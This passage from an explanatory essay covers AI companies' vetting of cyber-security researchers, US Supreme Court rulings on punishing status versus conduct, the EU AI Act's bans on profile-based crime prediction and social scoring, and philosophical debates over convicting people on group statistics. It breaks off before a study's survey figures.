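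Independent researchers gain less from such arrangements. Both companies admit individuals to their lower tiers, but individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, even if they need to write an exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious. Even the lower tiers can be unpredictable. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but remaining ineligible, although Anthropic had approved them instantly. This is one person's account, and the researcher suspected a bug. But OpenAI also acknowledges that it removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error and asked them to apply again. If an applicant remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days.

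Applicants also have to give up personal data. OpenAI asks individuals for a government ID and runs checks like those a bank makes on new customers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Some security researchers use pseudonyms because they expose powerful companies or governments, and they would have to trust an AI company with their real names. Unlike a password, a leaked passport scan can't easily be changed. In return, the public gets some protection, but OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

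A company could in some cases reduce these burdens by checking authorization directly. It could give the user a random code and ask her to place it on the server she wants to test, much as firms that issue security certificates check who controls a website. An independent researcher could pass without a famous employer or a passport. This check wouldn't stop a criminal who already controls the server, and it wouldn't work for software that anyone can download and study at home, so companies would still need to vet people for some of the most dangerous work.

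## Two laws that separate conduct from status

An AI company can mostly decide for itself whether to judge a request or the person making it, but governments have less freedom. The US Constitution stops American governments from punishing someone merely for a status, and the EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime from a personal profile alone. The American rule dates from 1962 and isn't about AI, but the judges who argued over it had to decide when a rule about conduct is really a rule about status.

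### The crime of being an addict

One evening in Los Angeles, a police officer examined the arms of a man named Robinson and saw scars, a scab and what looked like needle marks. Robinson was doing nothing illegal at the time. Another officer saw him the next morning and found no sign of intoxication or withdrawal. Robinson said the marks came from an allergy he had developed in the army.

California law made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum of 90 days in jail. The trial judge told the jury to convict if Robinson had used drugs in Los Angeles or had been an addict while there. Addiction was a continuing offence, so the police could arrest an addict "at any time before he reforms". The jury convicted him without stating which of the two it had found.

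The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Robinson v. California* (1962) under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The Court held that ninety days in jail is not cruel in itself, but that even one day would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold. Addiction is also an illness, and some people acquire it from prescribed medicine or are born with it. States could still punish people for buying, possessing or using drugs, and could confine addicts for treatment.

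Needle marks are evidence of injecting, which is conduct, but California used them to prove a status. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that Robinson had ever taken drugs in California.

### Conduct that people can't avoid

In December 1966 the police in Austin, Texas, arrested Leroy Powell for being drunk in public. One court fined him $20 and a second raised the fine to $50. A psychiatrist testified that Powell was a chronic alcoholic whose compulsion to drink was "exceedingly strong" but "not completely overpowering". Powell's lawyer argued that the fine punished him for his illness.

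In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Powell's conviction for public drunkenness by five votes to four. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four of the five, said that Texas had punished Powell for appearing drunk in public on a particular occasion, not for being an alcoholic. Marshall also doubted that Powell had no control over his drinking, since he had stopped after one drink on the morning of his trial, though Powell said that somebody had given him that drink and he had no money for another.

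Justice Byron White, who cast the deciding fifth vote against Powell, thought the Robinson decision might protect an alcoholic who could not resist drinking. But Powell had not shown that he was unable to stay off the streets while drunk. The four dissenters would have barred punishment for an act that a disease compels, so five of the nine justices were open to the idea that some acts are too involuntary to punish.

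The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024). Grants Pass, Oregon, has about 38,000 residents, and about 600 of them are homeless on a given day. The city bans sleeping on pavements, camping on public land and parking overnight in its parks. Camping includes putting down bedding "for the purpose of maintaining a temporary place to live". A first violation can bring a fine, and repeated violations can bring a 30-day ban from the parks. Anyone who breaks that ban can go to jail for up to 30 days.

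Lower courts had stopped the city from enforcing these rules against homeless people because the city had more homeless people than available shelter beds. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the rules forbid an action, whoever does it. They apply to a homeless person, a backpacker on holiday and a student who camps outside a municipal building in protest.

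In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called this "a fantasy" (Talking Points Memo's *Sotomayor Sums Up Supreme Court’s New Ruling For The Homeless*). The city's deputy police chief knew of no one with a home who had been ticketed for camping. Sotomayor also argued that people without access to shelter could obey only by leaving town (Courthouse News' *Homeless people can be fined for sleeping outside, Supreme Court rules*). The ban's wording partly supports her, since "a temporary place to live" describes a homeless man's blanket better than a stargazer's. But a backpacker who spent the night in a park would also break the rule.

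The majority's test was whether the government had to prove an act, while the dissent's was whether the person could have obeyed the law.

| Case | What the government had to prove | Could the person have obeyed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | He was an addict | Only by ceasing to be one | Struck down |
| Powell | He was drunk in public | Disputed | Upheld |
| Grants Pass | Someone camped on public land | Without a shelter bed, only by leaving town | Upheld |

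The majority's best argument is that judges can't reliably tell which acts are involuntary. The trial court had counted none of the local shelter's beds as available, partly because the shelter banned smoking and required attendance at religious services. It is debatable whether someone who turns down such a bed has no choice but to sleep outside. San Francisco told the Court that homeless people had rejected more than half of its offers of shelter and services. Gorsuch wanted voters and their representatives to settle such questions. The majority also pointed to remaining protections, including a defence of necessity and rules against selective prosecution, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court upholds ban on sleeping in public*.

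Some cases are still easy to decide, despite these hard ones. If every shelter has turned a woman away, she has nowhere legal to sleep in Grants Pass, and a judge could recognize this without a general theory of free will. The majority's test is easier to apply, but it lets a government punish people with a particular status by banning something they can't avoid doing.

The city's rules, as written, are about conduct, but the tickets went to 1.6% of the residents. The Dutch student-grant checks had a similar gap between a neutral rule and the people it affected, which Dutch authorities treated as indirect discrimination. The Eighth Amendment has no comparable test of a rule's effects.

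The Robinson decision also has little bearing on risk scores, because it concerns what a government may punish as a crime. The Supreme Court has never extended this part of the Eighth Amendment to civil fines. A police force could score addicts as likely thieves and watch them more closely without violating Robinson, as long as a conviction for theft still required proof of theft. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group critical of the 2024 ruling, says Robinson is now relevant only to laws that punish pure status.

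### The EU ban on predicting crime from a profile

European law intervenes earlier, when somebody makes the prediction. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It has three conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a human being, rather than a company, will commit a criminal offence.
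- The assessment rests solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

There is also an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) explain *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, health, reliability, behaviour or movements. *Traits and characteristics* include nationality, place of birth, address, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The aim is for people to be judged on their actual behaviour.

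The ban does not follow the line between conduct and status exactly, because profiling can use data on behaviour. A score based on someone's shopping and travel, for example, is still a profile. An assessment falls clearly outside the ban only if it uses facts about conduct connected to a crime.

In the Commission's main example, the police use a system to predict crimes such as terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Commission considers this system banned. It says a tool that scores children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is probably banned too, which would mean the ban also covers some association criteria.

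### How much turns on "solely"

Suppose the police add a sixth item to those five. If it is an unpaid parking fine, the system probably remains banned, because the Commission requires any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". If it is a verified conversation in which the suspect tries to buy weapons for a robbery, the police have an objective fact linked to a crime and may use software to support their investigation. Many items fall in between, such as a ten-year-old conviction for theft or an anonymous tip, and the Commission leaves these to case-by-case assessment.

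Once a system has such facts, the ban doesn't limit how much weight the system gives to status. The Commission accepts, for example, that a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial may consult a tool trained on criminal histories, age group, income and employment status. Two people accused of the same robbery could receive different scores because one has a job. The judge already has a concrete accusation to assess, which is a good reason to treat this case differently from a search for future terrorists, but the defendant's income still isn't evidence about the robbery.

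The exception also depends on the order of events. An officer who already suspects someone based on verifiable facts may use a system to help assess that suspicion. If the software flags the person first and the officer then approves the result, the exception doesn't apply, because there was no earlier assessment for the system to support.

Predictions about places are outside the ban as well. The police may use a map of likely burglaries to plan their patrols, but if they add a neighbourhood's score to the profile of someone who lives there, the Commission treats the system as assessing people. Private firms are mostly free to look for fraud in their own interest, as the insurer in the network study did. The ban can cover a bank with a legal duty to screen its customers for money laundering, although it should not apply if the bank follows the money-laundering rules. The Act doesn't apply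 to purely military systems, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Lavender.

Crime-prediction systems outside the ban generally count as "high-risk" and must meet requirements such as human oversight. A system outside the ban can still work badly, as the Dutch probation service's OxRec, which predicts reoffending, shows. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The service used it about 44,000 times a year, so at that rate it misjudged about 11,000 cases. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

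### Real conduct used in the wrong place

Article 5(1)(c), the ban on social scoring, can forbid the use even of true information about what someone did. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must lead to worse treatment that is either

- in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or
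- unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The prediction need not concern a crime, and the score need not be the sole basis for the decision, as long as it plays a sufficiently important part. Being singled out for an extra inspection counts as worse treatment.

One of the European Commission's examples is a city that scores its residents' trustworthiness. Residents lose points for returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day or doing too little volunteering, and those with low scores can lose public benefits. Returning a library book late is conduct that breaks a rule. But it has little to do with anyone's need for benefits, and losing them is a far heavier penalty than the offence deserves.

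By contrast, an insurer may raise a driver's premium because a device in her car recorded speeding, provided that the increase is proportionate to the risk. A city would find it much harder to justify using the same recording to refuse her housing benefit. Under this ban, conduct used to judge people therefore has to be relevant to the decision.

Status criteria can fail the same test. The Commission objects to a welfare agency predicting fraud from a spouse's nationality or from whether someone has an internet connection, but it allows an agency to look for fraud using lawfully collected data that is relevant to allocating the benefit. This favours the French family-benefits agency over its challengers, because the Commission's wording does not distinguish between calculating a benefit and suspecting a claimant of fraud.

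### Would the bans have covered DUO and Smart Check?

The Dutch student-grant agency (DUO) and the city of Amsterdam both stopped their fraud scoring in 2023, before the bans applied. Their systems are still useful test cases because both relied mostly on people's status and circumstances to look for false claims.

The ban on crime prediction can apply to benefit fraud only if benefit fraud is a criminal offence. The Commission excludes administrative offences, giving investigations of irregularities in tax and public spending as examples. But a national government can't escape the ban just by calling an offence administrative, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. Courts consider how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty can be.

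A fine meant to deter others is a punishment, but taking back a grant that a student was not entitled to hardly is. In *Bonda* (2012), one of the judgments the Commission cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that cutting a farmer's subsidies after a false declaration about his land was not a criminal penalty. DUO withdrew grants and also imposed fines. The fines give some reason to count misuse of the grant as criminal, but it is uncertain whether it is. There is less reason to treat the misuse that Smart Check looked for as criminal, because it checked welfare applications before the city had paid anything. The Future of Privacy Forum also thinks the boundary between criminal and administrative offences may need clarification.

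An agency could exploit this boundary. The Commission says that a tax authority would normally break the ban on crime prediction if it predicted "criminal tax offences" from dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. If the authority said it was looking for "irregularities", that ban might not apply, even if it ran the same model on the same tax returns. The social-scoring ban could still apply, so it is the more important ban for benefit claimants.

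| Question | DUO's score | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Probably not | Yes |
| Does it predict a criminal offence? | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Does it rest solely on profiling? | Yes for many students | Yes |
| Does it use unrelated data, or use data without justification? | Probably, for education | Mostly not |

DUO's staff chose the weights, and the AI Act's preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people. The original score would therefore probably have fallen outside both bans. If DUO had trained a model on the same features, the model would have predicted misuse from education, age and address, which are all personal characteristics. The formula also had a correction worth up to 36 of the maximum 180 points, partly for mismatches between official records. A mismatch is an objective fact, but it may be a clerical error, so it is doubtful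 whether it is linked closely enough to a false claim.

A trained version would have been harder to defend under the social-scoring ban. One of the Commission's examples of a banned system looks for fraud in student housing grants using internet connections, family status or level of education, criteria that the Commission says "do not seem relevant, nor justified". It would have been a poor defence for DUO to say that it needs to know a student's education to pay the grant, since its own investigation found that education type was too weakly linked to misuse. DUO might have done better to argue that it scored a snapshot of its records and so did not evaluate anyone "over a certain period of time".

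Amsterdam's model would probably have been allowed under both bans. The city needs to know an applicant's income, assets and housing to decide on welfare, and the model did not use nationality or gender. Its use of the number of past addresses is harder to justify, but that was only one of 15 features. In tests, the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, but neither ban limits unequal error rates. To challenge those errors, an applicant would have had to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

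### Enforcement and amendments up to late 2026

National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that none had announced any action. In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections, which included the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). That agency is responsible for the ban on social scoring, but the Danish data protection authority is responsible for the ban on crime prediction (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*). The inspections are therefore unlikely to clarify what "solely" means.

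Since 2 December 2026, the EU's list of banned practices has also included systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, which added this ban, also postponed parts of the Act and set new deadlines in 2027 (Addicting Info, *The EU AI Act explained*).

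The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean. The Commission relies partly on judgments under older laws. In 2022 the Court ruled that when software searches airline passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals, a person must review every match individually, using objective criteria. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision even if another company uses it to refuse a loan. An agency that buys its scores from a contractor may therefore be responsible for how it uses them.

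Older laws have also stopped whole systems. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government fraud-detection system, was unlawful. Poland abandoned its profiling of unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional.

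## The moral argument about judging individuals by group statistics

The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile applies even if the profile is right 99 times out of 100. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a rule makes sense, often using a hypothetical crime with undisputed statistics.

A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. The other prisoner knew nothing of the plan and could not have stopped it. No witness or recording shows which prisoner stayed out of the attack. A prosecutor picks one of the hundred at random and charges him. The chance that he is guilty is 99%, yet most people think a court should not convict him.

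### The prisoners, the rodeo and the taxi

This version adapts a case by the law professor Charles Nesson. His paper *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979) is about laws that let a jury infer guilt from a suspicious circumstance, such as inferring that a man found at an illegal still was operating it. He argued that proof beyond reasonable doubt rules out an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt" in a particular case.

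Two years earlier the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Nobody issued tickets, and the organizers sue one spectator for the price of admission. A civil court needs to find only that he more likely than not didn't pay, and the chance that he didn't is 50.1%. By the same reasoning the organizers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

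In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) describes a driver who breaks both legs while swerving to avoid a taxi. It was too dark to see the taxi's colour, but six of the ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the other four to Green Cab. In a second case, two men independently fire shotguns at an enemy, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills the enemy.

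| Case | Evidence against the defendant | Chance that it is right | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 99 of 100 attacked | 99% | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Shotguns | He fired 95 of 100 pellets | 95% | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Taxi | It owns 6 of 10 taxis | 60% | More likely than not |
| Rodeo | 501 of 1,000 did not pay | 50.1% | More likely than not |

On a plain reading, the evidence meets the standard of proof in every case. Thomson cites a survey in which over two-thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at a probability of 95% or less. Non-philosophers are also reluctant to convict. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

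Statistics in real trials are often wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) recounts the case of Janet and Malcolm Collins, whom a Los Angeles jury convicted of a 1964 robbery. They matched a description of an interracial couple in a yellow car, a man with a beard and moustache and a woman with a blonde ponytail. A mathematician multiplied the frequencies of these features and got 1 in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because multiplying assumes that the features are unrelated, but men with beards often have moustaches too. Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that the couple were innocent. If their chance of guilt before the match was 1 in 6 million, the match would raise it only to about two-thirds.

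The prisoners' case removes all such errors. If the conviction still seems wrong, bad arithmetic can't be the reason.

The difference between two error rates may be part of the reason. Suppose the prosecutor charged all 100 prisoners and the court convicted each of them on the same evidence. The false discovery rate would be only 1%, since 99 of the 100 convictions would be right, but the false positive rate would be 100%, because the one innocent man would certainly be convicted. If the court relied instead on a camera that wrongly identified 1% of innocent people, he would have a 99% chance of acquittal.

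Schauer (2021) objects in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* that the prisoners and the rodeo are not real puzzles, because courts don't try people for unspecified acts. A prosecutor has to charge a prisoner with a specific act, such as stabbing the guard in the chest. If there was one such wound, the chance that this prisoner inflicted it is 1%, not 99%. Likewise, a man who boasts in a bar that he committed one of the city's ten recent burglaries can't be convicted of "a burglary".

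This objection doesn't fully resolve the prisoners example, since many legal systems punish people for taking part in a riot, regardless of who struck which blow. Schauer also accepts that it doesn't apply to cases like the taxi example, because there was only one crash. But it does identify a weakness of risk scores. A high score suggests that a person has probably done something wrong but doesn't specify what, which makes it hard to rebut. Dutch parents had the same problem when the tax authorities would not tell them which statement was false.

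### A causal link between the evidence and the act

Thomson thinks the statistics lack a causal connection with the defendant's act. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. If a party Red Cab gave its drivers that evening had turned into a drunken brawl, that would explain why one of its taxis was weaving across the road. The share of red taxis in town doesn't explain the crash or result from it.

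Thomson's argument for requiring causally connected evidence is about luck, not reliability, since an eyewitness can be wrong more often than a statistic. Suppose Bert has five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. His friend Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but Alfred doesn't know it, and he would be wrong to say "I know you'll lose" and persuade Bert to throw the tickets away. It would be different if Alfred knew that the seller had destroyed Bert's ticket stubs before the draw. A jury that convicts the man with 95 pellets is in Alfred's original position. If its verdict is true, that is luck, and Thomson thinks it is unjust to punish someone when only luck makes the verdict right.

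Some statistics pass this test. If a company's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

The test also explains why distance from the parents' home was better evidence of cheating than type of education in the Dutch student-grant score. Cheating can lead a student to register an address near the parents' home, but it can't lead a student to enrol at a vocational school.

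But Thomson's test admits too much evidence. The drunken party counts as evidence because it could cause a crash, and by that standard poverty could count as evidence of theft, since being poor sometimes causes people to steal. Thomson could reply that a general tendency doesn't show why this particular thief stole. Still, a court would need some further principle to exclude poverty.

### Evidence that would have been different

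Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replace the causal test by asking whether the court would still have found against the defendant if he had not done what was alleged. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person who holds it would most probably not have done so had it been false.

In one example, a bus causes an accident. In the first version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the second, there is no witness, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have said so. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court relying on its market share would still have found against it.

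DNA evidence is also statistical, but it passes this test. If the defendant had not left the blood at the scene, the laboratory would probably not have reported a match with him.

Most status features are insensitive in this sense. A student's age and type of school stay the same whether or not she lies about her address.

Enoch and colleagues then ask why a court should care. They imagine choosing between two legal systems for one's children. One convicts only on evidence that amounts to knowledge, while the other accepts statistics and convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be "knowledge fetishism". It is hard to disagree, because an innocent person in prison gains nothing from the court having used a better kind of evidence.

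What they offer instead is an argument about incentives, adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. A law deters people only if breaking it makes punishment more likely than obeying it does. A person who thinks only of money will obey if

fine × (chance of the fine if he breaks the rule − chance if he obeys) > what he gains by breaking it

Suppose John can buy a $20 ticket to a stadium or climb the fence, and the fine is $100. Nearly everyone else has climbed the fence. His expected costs depend on the court's evidence:

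| The court relies on | John climbs the fence | John buys a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| The share of people who climbed | $100 | $120 |
| A guard who is right 70% of the time | $70 | $50 |

If the court relies on statistics about the crowd, John pays the fine whatever he does, so he might as well not buy a ticket. The guard makes many mistakes, but his testimony depends on what John does, so it gives John a reason to buy one.

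This is a good argument against punishing people for the behaviour of a crowd, but it doesn't apply to every case. Suppose there are ten accidents with unidentified buses, of which Blue Bus caused seven and its rival three. A court that goes by market share makes Blue Bus pay for all ten. If Blue Bus trains its drivers better and prevents two accidents, it pays for eight, so it still has a full incentive to be careful, but its rival has none because it never pays. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives vary between kinds of offence, and that their account gives no reason to distrust statistics where those incentives are absent.

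Incentives also don't seem to fully explain people's discomfort. If the prison closed the next day and nobody ever heard how the court reached its verdict, convicting the prisoner would have no effect on anyone's future behaviour, but it would hardly seem fairer. Enoch and colleagues would say that the remaining discomfort reflects a concern with knowledge, which the law should ignore. Others take it as a sign that the prisoner has a right not to be convicted in this way.

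### The right to be treated as an individual

Judges and philosophers often speak of a right to be treated as an individual, but they disagree about what it protects. It can't simply be a right to decisions based on more personal detail. A model with 100 features can tailor its score to a 31-year-old man with two convictions and a part-time job, but the score is still based on how often other people like him were arrested.

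The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's influential account bases the right to be treated as an individual on autonomy. Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* summarizes it as two conditions. Whoever judges a person must consider the choices by which she has shaped her life and recognize that she can still choose differently. Statistics are allowed if they include relevant information about her choices and leave room for new ones, but the judge doesn't have to go to unreasonable lengths to collect that information. On this view, a parole board could look at reoffending rates, but it would wrong a prisoner if it ignored the five years he had spent getting sober.

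Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that the right is really a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Crimes by some members of a group don't weaken the other members' claim to be left alone. If the police stop young men more often because some young men steal cars, the honest ones bear a cost for something they didn't do. Jorgensen sets three conditions for using a feature to predict crime:

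- People can deliberately control it.
- They can find out that it counts against them.
- Any extra burden they can't avoid brings a larger benefit to the same people, not just to society as a whole.

Jorgensen's conditions cut across the distinction between status, association and conduct:

| Feature | Kind of criterion | Jorgensen's view |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race | Status | Excluded, since nobody can avoid them |
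| Neighbourhood, income, education | Mostly status | Excluded, since few people can realistically escape them |
| Acquaintances' arrest records | Association | Excluded as a sign of disadvantage |
| Earlier contact with the police | Partly conduct | Excluded for the same reason |
| Membership of a violent organization | Association | Acceptable if people know it counts |
| Buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate | Conduct, though lawful | Acceptable if people know it counts |

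The last row concerns a fertilizer that can also be used to make bombs. A farmer who buys it for his fields may get a visit from the police, but he can expect this and keep his receipts.

Excluding so many features makes prediction less accurate. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in decisions on bail and sentencing, uses up to 137 features and predicts rearrest with about 68% accuracy. According to Jorgensen, a formula that uses only a defendant's date of birth and number of earlier convictions does at least as well. Age is therefore one of the most useful predictors, but Jorgensen's first condition forbids using it. Jorgensen accepts this and doubts that a tool limited to permissible features would predict street crime well enough to be worth using. Such a tool looks more promising for fraud and other white-collar crimes, because each crime has more victims and an extra audit usually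 does suspects little harm.

Sabera thinks Jorgensen concedes too much. Sabera argues that the right forbids using predictions to justify punishment or policing, and that algorithms should only help find the causes of crime, so that governments can reduce it through measures such as education. Sabera also objects that it would be odd to treat fraudsters more harshly than murderers just because fraud is easier to predict. That objection is fair for sentencing but less so for audits, since inspecting an accountant's books is not a punishment.

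Another odd consequence of Jorgensen's reading is that cash bail would violate the right to be treated as an individual, because bail, typically $10,000, keeps poor defendants in jail while others go home. That may well be unjust, but a judge who sets the amount after carefully studying the defendant's case has not used a group statistic. If the right covers this too, "treated as an individual" is a misleading name for it.

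### The case for generalizing

Schauer, who defended generalization in a 2003 book, and the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubt that any evidence about an individual is independent of what happened to others. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see things in good light usually report them correctly. Enoch and colleagues point out that if a witness is right 70% of the time, about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue Bus vehicles belong to someone else. The defendant in each of those 30 cases loses because the witness is right in the other 70.

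Past conduct raises the same difficulty. Suppose 60% of people with three burglary convictions commit another burglary within two years. A judge who keeps a man with three convictions in jail because he is "a proven burglar" is using a fact about the man's own life. But the prediction that he will commit another burglary depends on what other burglars did, and 40 out of 100 men like him would not have committed one in that time. Enoch and colleagues themselves suggest that evidence of character could be seen as statistics about a single person.

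Treating people individually can also leave them worse off. Jorgensen cites Lippert-Rasmussen's point that it may conflict with the equal application of general laws. A flat speed limit, for example, is in a sense unfair to excellent drivers, but few people would prefer that the police assess each driver's skill at the roadside.

Refusing to combine probabilities can also produce strange results. Schauer imagines a man whom four women independently accuse of sexual assault. Each accusation is 80% likely to be true, so a jury that requires more than 90% must acquit him on every charge. But the chance that he is guilty of at least one assault is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%. Schauer suggests that the law should perhaps allow a conviction here. Convicting this man is much easier to accept than convicting the prisoner, although the probability of guilt is similar. Sensitivity helps to explain why, because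 four women would probably not have independently accused him if he had assaulted nobody.

The defenders of generalization are right that all evidence is uncertain and depends on regularities. Thomson grants that this may be true but replies that it doesn't matter. A court can use statistics to decide how far to trust the link between a red taxi and a witness's report of one, which is different from counting the red taxis in town. The defenders' argument does refute the popular idea that conduct is individual evidence and status is statistical evidence. A man's record of a past burglary is individual evidence that he committed it and statistical evidence that he will commit another.

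### What remains of the distinction

There are still reasons to prefer conduct when predicting, but they are matters of degree. One is that people have more control over their conduct: the burglar could have avoided his record, whereas nobody chooses to be 19. But some facts that look like choices depend heavily on circumstances. Sabera points out that people who grew up in a high-crime area are more likely to have friends who have been arrested. A man could in theory drop those friends, but they may include his brother and everyone he knew at school.

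It also matters that people have fair warning of what will count against them. A driver knows she can lose her licence for speeding, but she can't know that a model will one day find a correlation between fraud and, say, changing phone contracts in December. Jorgensen compares this to retroactive law, because a harmless act comes to count as a sign of crime after the person has done it. Publishing the features would give people warning about future acts, and Jorgensen argues that people can game a published feature without changing their real behaviour only if it is loosely connected with the offence.

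The incentive argument counts both for and against using past conduct. If courts hold a record against people, those without one have more reason to stay out of trouble, but those who already have one have less, because they will be suspected whatever they do. Letting records expire after some years would keep most of the added incentive for the first group and limit the loss of incentive for the second.

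The hardest problem is that authorities don't observe everyone equally. As with the student-grant checks, a group that officials watch more closely has more recorded offences, even if it behaves no worse than others. A bail tool that adds points for a drug conviction will penalize more men in a heavily policed district. These men did carry drugs, but they can complain that men elsewhere did the same and have a clean record, partly because of where they live. A conduct criterion applied to such records therefore has some of the effect of a status criterion, even if every entry is correct.

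A prior offence is usually a better ground for a decision about someone than age or address, because the person committed it and could have known it would count. It is a weaker ground than it seems when the police watch some people much more closely than others, or when the offence is minor and long past.

### Checks, refusals and punishments

The prisoners' case is about punishment, so its lesson doesn't apply unchanged to a tax audit. Thomson's account of knowledge suggests why. Someone who put cold chicken in the fridge that morning can say it is there without checking, because the worst outcome is a wasted walk to the kitchen. If a terrible loss depended on it, she ought to get up and look. The worse it would be to act wrongly, compared with failing to act when one should, the surer one needs to be before acting.

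As with an AI company's decision to refuse a request, the threshold depends on how the harm of acting wrongly compares with the harm of wrongly failing to act. If a needless look at a file does a ninth as much harm as missing a fraud, a 10% chance of fraud is enough to justify looking. If convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court needs a 95% probability of guilt. But if the threshold were the only requirement, the court would convict the prisoner, whose probability of guilt is 99%. Anyone who rejects that conviction has to add a requirement about the kind of evidence.

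For a *check*, the extra requirement seems too strict. An inspector has to choose whom to inspect first, and an inspection can produce evidence that depends on what the person did. Enoch and colleagues note that using statistics often raises no suspicion when officials allocate resources or take precautions. Searching all 100 prisoners for the guard's missing keys would be reasonable, even though one of them is innocent.

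Checks still burden the people checked, and the burden adds up over time. If an agency inspects 20% of one group each year and 2% of another, an honest member of the first group has an 89% chance of at least one inspection in ten years, compared with 18% for the second. Even if no single inspection is a serious wrong, Jorgensen's third condition is meant to prevent this pattern. A check also becomes more like a punishment if the agency stops payments until the person clears herself. Nesson objected on related grounds to laws that let juries infer guilt "unless" the defendant explained himself, because his silence then makes up for evidence the prosecution lacks.

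A *refusal*, such as of a job or a loan, lies in between. It concerns the future, so there is no act yet for the evidence to depend on. But an employer can ask a similar question about ability: would the evidence look different if this applicant couldn't do the work? A work sample would, but the applicant's age would not. A refusal can also do more harm when many others use the same criterion. An ex-offender whom one landlord turns away can try the next, but if every landlord in the city buys the same score, he may have nowhere to live.

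*Punishment* needs the strictest standard, and American judges have applied it even to people who were certainly guilty of something. Jorgensen describes the case of Charles Shonubi, whom a court convicted of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips, although the authorities had weighed the drugs from only one. The sentencing judge first multiplied that amount by eight. After an appeal, the prosecution estimated the total from seizures from other smugglers at the same airport. The appeal court rejected both estimates. It objected to the second, for instance, because the evidence concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi, whose guilt for one act did not allow the court to infer the rest from the behaviour of others.

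Bail and parole decisions are hard to place on this scale. Officially they are precautions, but a defendant who loses his job during three months in jail before trial has suffered as much as many convicted people. If the standard depends on the harm to the person, the standard for these decisions should be close to the one for punishment. Sabera would allow detention before a crime only in rare cases of grave danger, and would require that it be based on what the suspect had already done and not on a group he belongs to.

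### Which features people think are fair

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) told 576 Americans that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide whom to release before trial. They then listed ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, each with a sample question such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?", and asked respondents to rate on a seven-point scale whether it was fair to use each one.

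The researchers recruited 380 people through a survey company, to match the US population, and 196 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They published detailed figures for the second group:

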